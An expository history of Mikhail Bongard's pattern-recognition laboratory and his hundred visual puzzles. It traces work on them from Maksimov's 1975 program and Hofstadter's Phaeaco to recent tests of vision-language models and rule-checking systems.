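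Here φ₁(s) to φ_N(s) are the responses of the N units to a picture *s*, and the *w*s are weights. The machine put the picture in one class if the sum exceeded a threshold and in the other if it did not. Training changed the weights but not the units, so the random wiring fixed the machine's features before training began.

A. P. Petrov, almost certainly the Alexander Petrov who had joined Nyberg's laboratory as a postgraduate, showed what was wrong with this. Suppose the points of the grid are shuffled in the same way for every picture. Triangles and squares turn into scattered specks, and a person can no longer see what the pictures in each class have in common. For a randomly wired perceptron, however, the shuffled grid amounts to another random wiring. If such machines can learn a problem, they can therefore also learn its shuffled version. Petrov concluded that they make no use of geometry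 even when the task is to recognise geometric figures. When he simulated a perceptron on a computer, it behaved like a device that lays each new picture over a stored template.

This argument applies only to random wiring, not to a network whose units each take input from a group of neighbouring points. Perceptrons could still be useful, and Yakubovich's group had good results with machines of this general type. Drawings of the same handwritten digit on a small grid overlap enough for templates to work quite well. The argument matters when drawings of the same class share a shape or a relation but very few of the same points.

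One alternative was to give the machine good features from the start. Kharkevich, the director who took in Nyberg's laboratory in 1963, thought choosing these features was the central problem in recognition. V. S. Fain designed a machine that divided a drawing into small patches and described each as a straight line, a curve, a corner or a branching point. It could then identify a figure whatever its size, position or angle.

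In *A System for Teaching the Classification of Geometric Patterns*, Maksimov (1975) explains why Bongard's group did not think a fixed dictionary of this kind would be enough. Any such dictionary suits only a small number of problems. Words like "big" and "inside" change their meaning from one problem to the next, and sometimes between two drawings in the same problem. Many rules also concern a drawing as a whole rather than its fragments. Even with a good dictionary, a program still needs a way to search for the right description.

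### The book and its puzzles

Bongard set out the difficulties of this search in *Problema uznavaniya* (Nauka, Moscow, 1967). The title means "the problem of recognition" and uses the everyday Russian word for recognising a face, whereas Sochivko's survey uses the technical term for pattern recognition. The book also outlined a system intended to overcome these difficulties, and Maksimov later implemented part of it in a working program.

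According to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks, Bongard wrote in the preface that the book's ideas came jointly from Vaintsvaig, Maksimov, Smirnov and himself. Smirnov had worked with Bongard on the learning programs from the beginning, and Maksimov's interests are evident from his program, but Vaintsvaig's contribution is harder to identify.

The hundred puzzles in the appendix, which others later named after Bongard, are a hard test for a machine. Each puzzle has only twelve drawings to learn from, and the rules have so little in common that a feature built in to solve one puzzle usually doesn't help with the next.

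One of the easy puzzles has outlined figures on the left and filled-in figures on the right. The figures also differ in shape, but this does not matter. Maksimov's program has an operation that keeps only a picture's contour, which leaves an outlined figure unchanged but removes the interior of a filled one. The program compares each picture before and after the operation, and writes 1 if it is the same and 0 if it is not. If it writes six ones for the left and six zeros for the right, it has found a rule. Similarly, an operation that fills in every hollow separates convex figures from concave ones, because a convex figure has no hollows to fill.

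In one of the harder puzzles, every drawing has one figure inside another. On the left the inner figure has fewer corners than the outer one, and on the right it has more. Counting all the corners does not help, since a triangle inside a pentagon and a pentagon inside a triangle both have eight. Looking for triangles does not help either, because they can appear on both sides. A solver has to separate the two figures, identify the inner one, count the corners of each and compare the counts. Each step is simple, but the solver must combine them in the right order to get the feature that distinguishes the two sides.

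Maksimov's program constructs its own features by combining operations. Every operation takes in pictures, numbers or yes-or-no values and produces more of them, so the result of one operation can go into another. The program stores each result with a record of the operations that produced it. When a result separates the two sides, the program can trace the chain of operations back to the original drawings, and that chain expresses the rule.

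### Too many possible rules

Maksimov's program could not try every possible chain of operations, because the number of chains grows very quickly. With 20 operations there are 3.2 million possible chains of five. The M-20, which ran the program, carried out about 20,000 machine operations a second, or 18 million in one of the fifteen-minute turns that the laboratory used to get. That is fewer than six machine operations for each chain, and a single picture on Maksimov's grid had 2,880 points.

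A faster computer would not have removed the difficulty, because too many of the chains would have separated the drawings. Suppose that each chain answers yes or no at random for each of the twelve drawings. Two of the 4,096 possible sets of answers separate the sides perfectly, so about 1,560 of the 3.2 million chains would look like solutions by chance. Real operations do not behave randomly, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows that a chain can separate all twelve drawings without matching the rule that the person who drew the puzzle had in mind, which is what the solver has to find.

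Maksimov therefore required the program to find the same rule as people do. Its operations had to correspond to terms people use, such as contour, area, slope and part, and it had to try rules in roughly the order a person would. The American programmer Thomas Evans had avoided this problem with a program for visual analogies, which only had to choose among five given answers. A Bongard problem has no list of answers to choose from, so the rule a solver finds depends largely on the order of its search.

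Under this standard, a machine that found a correct but unusual rule would fail, even if the rule also fitted every further drawing of the same kind. That is reasonable if the aim is to model human thinking, as Bongard's was, but less obviously right for an engineer who only wants correct classifications.

An English translation, *Pattern Recognition*, came out in the United States in 1970. Its translator, Theodore Cheron, and its editor, Joseph Hawkins, both worked in industry, Cheron for a division of Philco-Ford and Hawkins for a company called Robot Research. The publisher's dust jacket called the book the first unified basic treatment of the subject by a single author, although the preface credited the ideas to four people.

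## Head of the laboratory, death in 1971 and later use of the work

Nyberg died in 1967, the year Bongard's book on recognition came out. The laboratory's staff elected Bongard as his successor over Byzov, who had published a monograph on the electrical activity of the retina in 1966.

Rozhkova and Sobolevski report that after the move of 1963 the group's official name changed from "Biophysics of Vision" to "Information Transmission in Sensory Systems". The group was also growing, and most of the newcomers of the late 1960s and early 1970s wanted to model the effects Yarbus had described or develop his ideas. One of them was Losev, the mathematician who had attended Bongard's lectures in 1967.

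### Colour constancy and the "Animal"

Bongard's work in these years included two papers on colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour when the light on it changes. This is harder to explain than a colour match, because the eye never receives the surface's properties separately from those of the light. The response of receptor type *i* is

rᵢ = Σ E(λ)R(λ)Sᵢ(λ), summed over all wavelengths λ

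where E(λ) is the light falling on the surface, R(λ) is the fraction that the surface reflects, and Sᵢ(λ) is the receptor's sensitivity. Suppose that at one wavelength the eye receives 12 units of light. A dark surface that reflects 20% of 60 units would send that much, and so would a pale one that reflects 60% of 20 units.

Comparing neighbouring surfaces helps because, at any single wavelength, the pale surface reflects three times as much light as the dark one, however bright the lamp. But receptors add up light over a broad range of wavelengths, so the ratio of their responses can shift when the spectrum of the light changes. Two surfaces that match in daylight may therefore differ under a lamp. This means constancy can only be approximate, and anyone proposing a theory of it has to specify the lights and surfaces for which it works.

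Rozhkova and Sobolevski write that Nyberg's and Bongard's ideas inspired Maksimov and Vaintsvaig, who also worked in the laboratory, to work on theories of both recognition and colour perception. In 1984 Maksimov published a book on how colours change with illumination.

Bongard also planned a simulated creature with Losev and Smirnov. Their paper, whose title translates as "A project for a model of the organisation of behaviour: 'Animal'", appeared in 1975 in a collection on the modelling of learning and behaviour, probably the memorial volume whose preface Losev later quoted. Vladimir Red'ko (2007), in *Models of adaptive behavior and problem of origin of intelligence*, describes the aim as modelling the adaptive behaviour of artificial organisms with a hierarchy of goals and subgoals, and dates the project loosely to the 1960s and 1970s. The three men probably worked on it between 1967,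 when Losev first encountered Bongard's ideas, and Bongard's death in 1971. The project may have produced a design and not a finished program, since the title refers to a project for a model.

The "Animal" went beyond the recognition programs by dealing with the choice of goals. The number-table program had only to answer a question Bongard gave it, whereas an animal has to decide for itself whether to look for food or hide from danger, and then which smaller steps will achieve that goal.

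Researchers abroad began to organise a field around such simulated animals, or "animats", in about 1990. Red'ko counts Bongard's project among its Russian forerunners, together with the work of Mikhail Tsetlin, who in the 1960s studied simple automata that adapt to their surroundings. *Theory of Functional Systems, Adaptive Critics and Neural Networks* describes an animat that Red'ko later designed with Prokhorov and Burtsev. Survival is at the top of its hierarchy, needs such as energy and safety are below it, and tactical goals are at the bottom. Each unit predicts the results of possible actions, usually chooses the one with the best predicted result, and corrects its predictions when they prove wrong. If a danger signal arrives while the animat is searching for food, the safety unit can interrupt the search.

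They call some of their ideas similar to Bongard's but do not say they took them from him. Their main source was Anokhin, the neurophysiologist who had argued in the 1960s that machines can only solve problems set by people.

### The accident

Smirnov is said to have recalled that Bongard was reluctant to take leave in the summer of 1971. Bongard still went to the Pamirs, a high mountain range in Central Asia. On 5 August he fell to his death while descending over ice and rock, roped to a companion. He was 46. He is buried near where he died.

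This account comes from memoirs by Tamm (2001) and Vishnevets (2005), both published at least 30 years after the accident. Foundalis, however, says that Bongard died on a hiking expedition. The accounts may differ only in wording, since Soviet "mountain tourism" included long treks over glaciers and high passes that required ropes.

### From Maksimov's program to Phaeaco

Maksimov's system of 1975, the first substantial program for Bongard's puzzles after his death, came from Bongard's laboratory. In the West, few people outside the field had heard of the puzzles until 1979, when the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter discussed them in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book about minds, machines and self-reference.

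Hofstadter also speculated about how a program could solve Bongard problems. It would make a rough description of each drawing, look for what the descriptions on one side had in common, and redescribe the drawings if the comparison failed. For example, a solver that first describes a drawing as "three small triangles" may have to redescribe it as one large triangle. Maksimov's program also built up descriptions in steps, but Hofstadter emphasized revising them more.

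He drew 56 more puzzles himself, some of them extremely hard, and never wrote down the answers. More than twenty years later, he looked at one and had to solve it as if somebody else had made it.

Foundalis worked in Hofstadter's research group at Indiana University and finished a program called Phaeaco in 2006. Its input was twelve black-and-white boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, with no list of the lines or shapes in them. Phaeaco had to work out from the pixels that a wobbly hand-drawn line was meant to be straight and a small black dot with a ragged edge was meant to be round, whereas a person ignores such flaws. It reliably solved about ten of the puzzles.

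Solving ten puzzles out of a hundred was a modest result, but Foundalis also wanted a general way to represent what people see. His theory was that abstract thought uses the same kind of representation. In January 2008 he explained that he had stopped because ethical issues in this line of research had frightened him.

### Ranking the possible rules

In 2018 Depeweg and colleagues approached the puzzles with a formal visual language. Image processing found the shapes in each drawing and some of their properties, and the language combined these into possible rules. The method then ranked the rules with Bayes' theorem:

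P(rule | drawings) ∝ P(rule) × P(drawings | rule)

The first factor on the right is the rule's probability before anyone looks at the drawings, and it can favour simple rules. The second is the probability of seeing these drawings if the rule is correct. Suppose a short rule and a long one both separate all twelve drawings and make them equally probable. If the short rule was ten times as probable as the long one before the drawings were seen, it is still ten times as probable afterwards.

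Giving each rule a probability addresses Maksimov's problem that many rules can fit twelve drawings by accident. It serves much the same purpose as his human-like order of search, but the result does not depend on which rule the program finds first. Depeweg and colleagues also took into account that Bongard had chosen his examples carefully to help the solver, whereas most theories of learning assume that examples are chosen at random.

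*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a subset of 35 puzzles, the rules to which the method assigned high probability agreed reasonably well with Bongard's own answers. The method still depended on its designers' vocabulary, and could not produce the right rule for a puzzle based on a property that this vocabulary could not express.

Other researchers kept the format but replaced the drawings. According to *RuleForge* (2026), Bongard-LOGO used programs to generate geometric figures, Bongard-HOI used photographs of people doing things with objects, and Bongard-OpenWorld used photographs with freely worded concepts. Bongard-HOI contains about 53,000 problems built from 242 concepts, or some 220 problems per concept. Having so many problems is useful for training a neural network, but the dataset lacks much of the variety that made Bongard's set hard.

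In Bongard-LOGO and Bongard-HOI, the solver only has to assign a new picture to one of the two sides. A random guess is right half the time, and a correct answer does not show which rule the solver used.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and images, were the first programs that could attempt all hundred original puzzles and answer in words. Wüst and colleagues tested eight of them. They gave each model one image with all twelve drawings from a puzzle, and the model had to state a rule for each side. Each model attempted every puzzle three times, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

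In two further versions, the model chose a rule from a list instead of inventing one. The list contained the answers to all hundred puzzles in one version and to only ten in the other. The table gives the average number of puzzles solved.

| Model | Own words | Choice of 100 | Choice of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 |
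| InternVL 2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 |
| Qwen2VL | 14 | 11 | 66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 16 | 59 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 |

Guessing from the short list would solve about ten puzzles, so the high scores in the last column show that the models could extract something useful from the drawings. But they had only nine wrong answers to rule out, so they may not have needed to understand the right one. Evans's analogy program had benefited from a short list in the same way.

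The models failed some surprisingly simple puzzles. None of them, in any attempt, solved one in which the figures lie towards the right of their boxes on one side and towards the left on the other. Another puzzle depends on which way a spiral turns. Even when Wüst and colleagues supplied that distinction and asked about each drawing separately, Claude and GPT-4o answered "clockwise" almost every time. Across the whole set, with the distinctions supplied, the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified all twelve drawings correctly in only 30 puzzles.

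Besides its difficulty with seeing the pictures, o1 often failed to select the right rule even when it could generate it. When the researchers asked it to list possible rules without choosing between them, the list included the right one for 72 puzzles. In the ordinary test it solved only 44, counting those it got right in at least two of three attempts.

The researchers also tested people, recruited online and paid a bonus for correct answers. The twenty who completed the study properly attempted 99 puzzles, because the instructions used the first as an example. The best solved 68 and the average was about 47, so o1 was not far behind a typical participant. However, the conditions were not ideal for the participants, because each of the three sessions had 33 puzzles and lasted about half an hour, which left less than a minute per puzzle.

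People and models also had difficulty with different puzzles. o1 failed to solve 31 puzzles that most participants solved, and it solved 16 that most participants could not. It did best with named geometric ideas such as convexity, which some participants may never have learned, while the participants did better with positions and directions.

### Programs that check the rule

In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) tried to help models choose between rules. A vision-language model first proposed twelve rules for each puzzle, with rules from other Bongard problems as examples. The system then tested each proposal, where possible by having the model write short programs that checked whether a drawing fit the rule.

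Many rules need a number that nobody can easily guess. One of Bongard's puzzles separates elongated figures from compact ones. A program can measure compactness as

C = 4πA/P²

where A is a figure's area and P its perimeter. A circle scores 1, a square about 0.79 and a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide about 0.26. The program still needs a dividing line somewhere between long and compact shapes. The system let the model suggest a range of values and then searched that range in fifteen steps for the value that sorted the drawings best. If no program classified at least 90% of the training drawings correctly, the system fell back on the model's reasoning in ordinary language.

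A rule counted as correct only if both human judges accepted it. On puzzles 2 to 100, GPT-4o solved 24 unaided and 31 with the system, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 unaided and 51 with it. Claude's 51 exceeded the human average of 47, though the people in that study had no examples of other rules to look at and no program to check their ideas.

The two methods of checking complemented each other: for Claude, programs did better than reasoning in words on spatial relations, but worse on general concepts. Neither method helps if the right rule is missing from the list. In one puzzle, every drawing on the left has a triangle on the concave side of an arc. Models could recognise triangles and concave shapes in other puzzles, but here the system never proposed a rule combining the two.

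Langenfeld and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the puzzles, which have been in print since 1967 and are on the web with their answers. They swapped the two sides of the puzzles, and the models classified the drawings about as accurately as before. This is weak evidence about the main result, because the researchers gave the models the rule in that test. A model that had memorised Bongard's answers could still have used them when it had to find the rule itself.

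The models in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores do not show what the models of late 2026 can do. Progress on ARC-AGI, another set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, suggests how quickly such results go out of date. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model, released in July 2026, scored 97.5% on the first version of the test, 90.4% on the harder second version and 30.2% on the third, which uses interactive environments. But the first two versions use grids of coloured squares that a model can receive as numbers, so a high score on them does not show that it can tell which way a drawn spiral turns.

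In October 2026, *RuleForge* still described models as struggling to work out abstract rules, but based this on earlier analyses. It also introduced Bongard-Forge100k, a new set of problems in which a model has to write a program that produces a new scene obeying the rule. Remembering the published answer to one of Bongard's puzzles would help little with this task.
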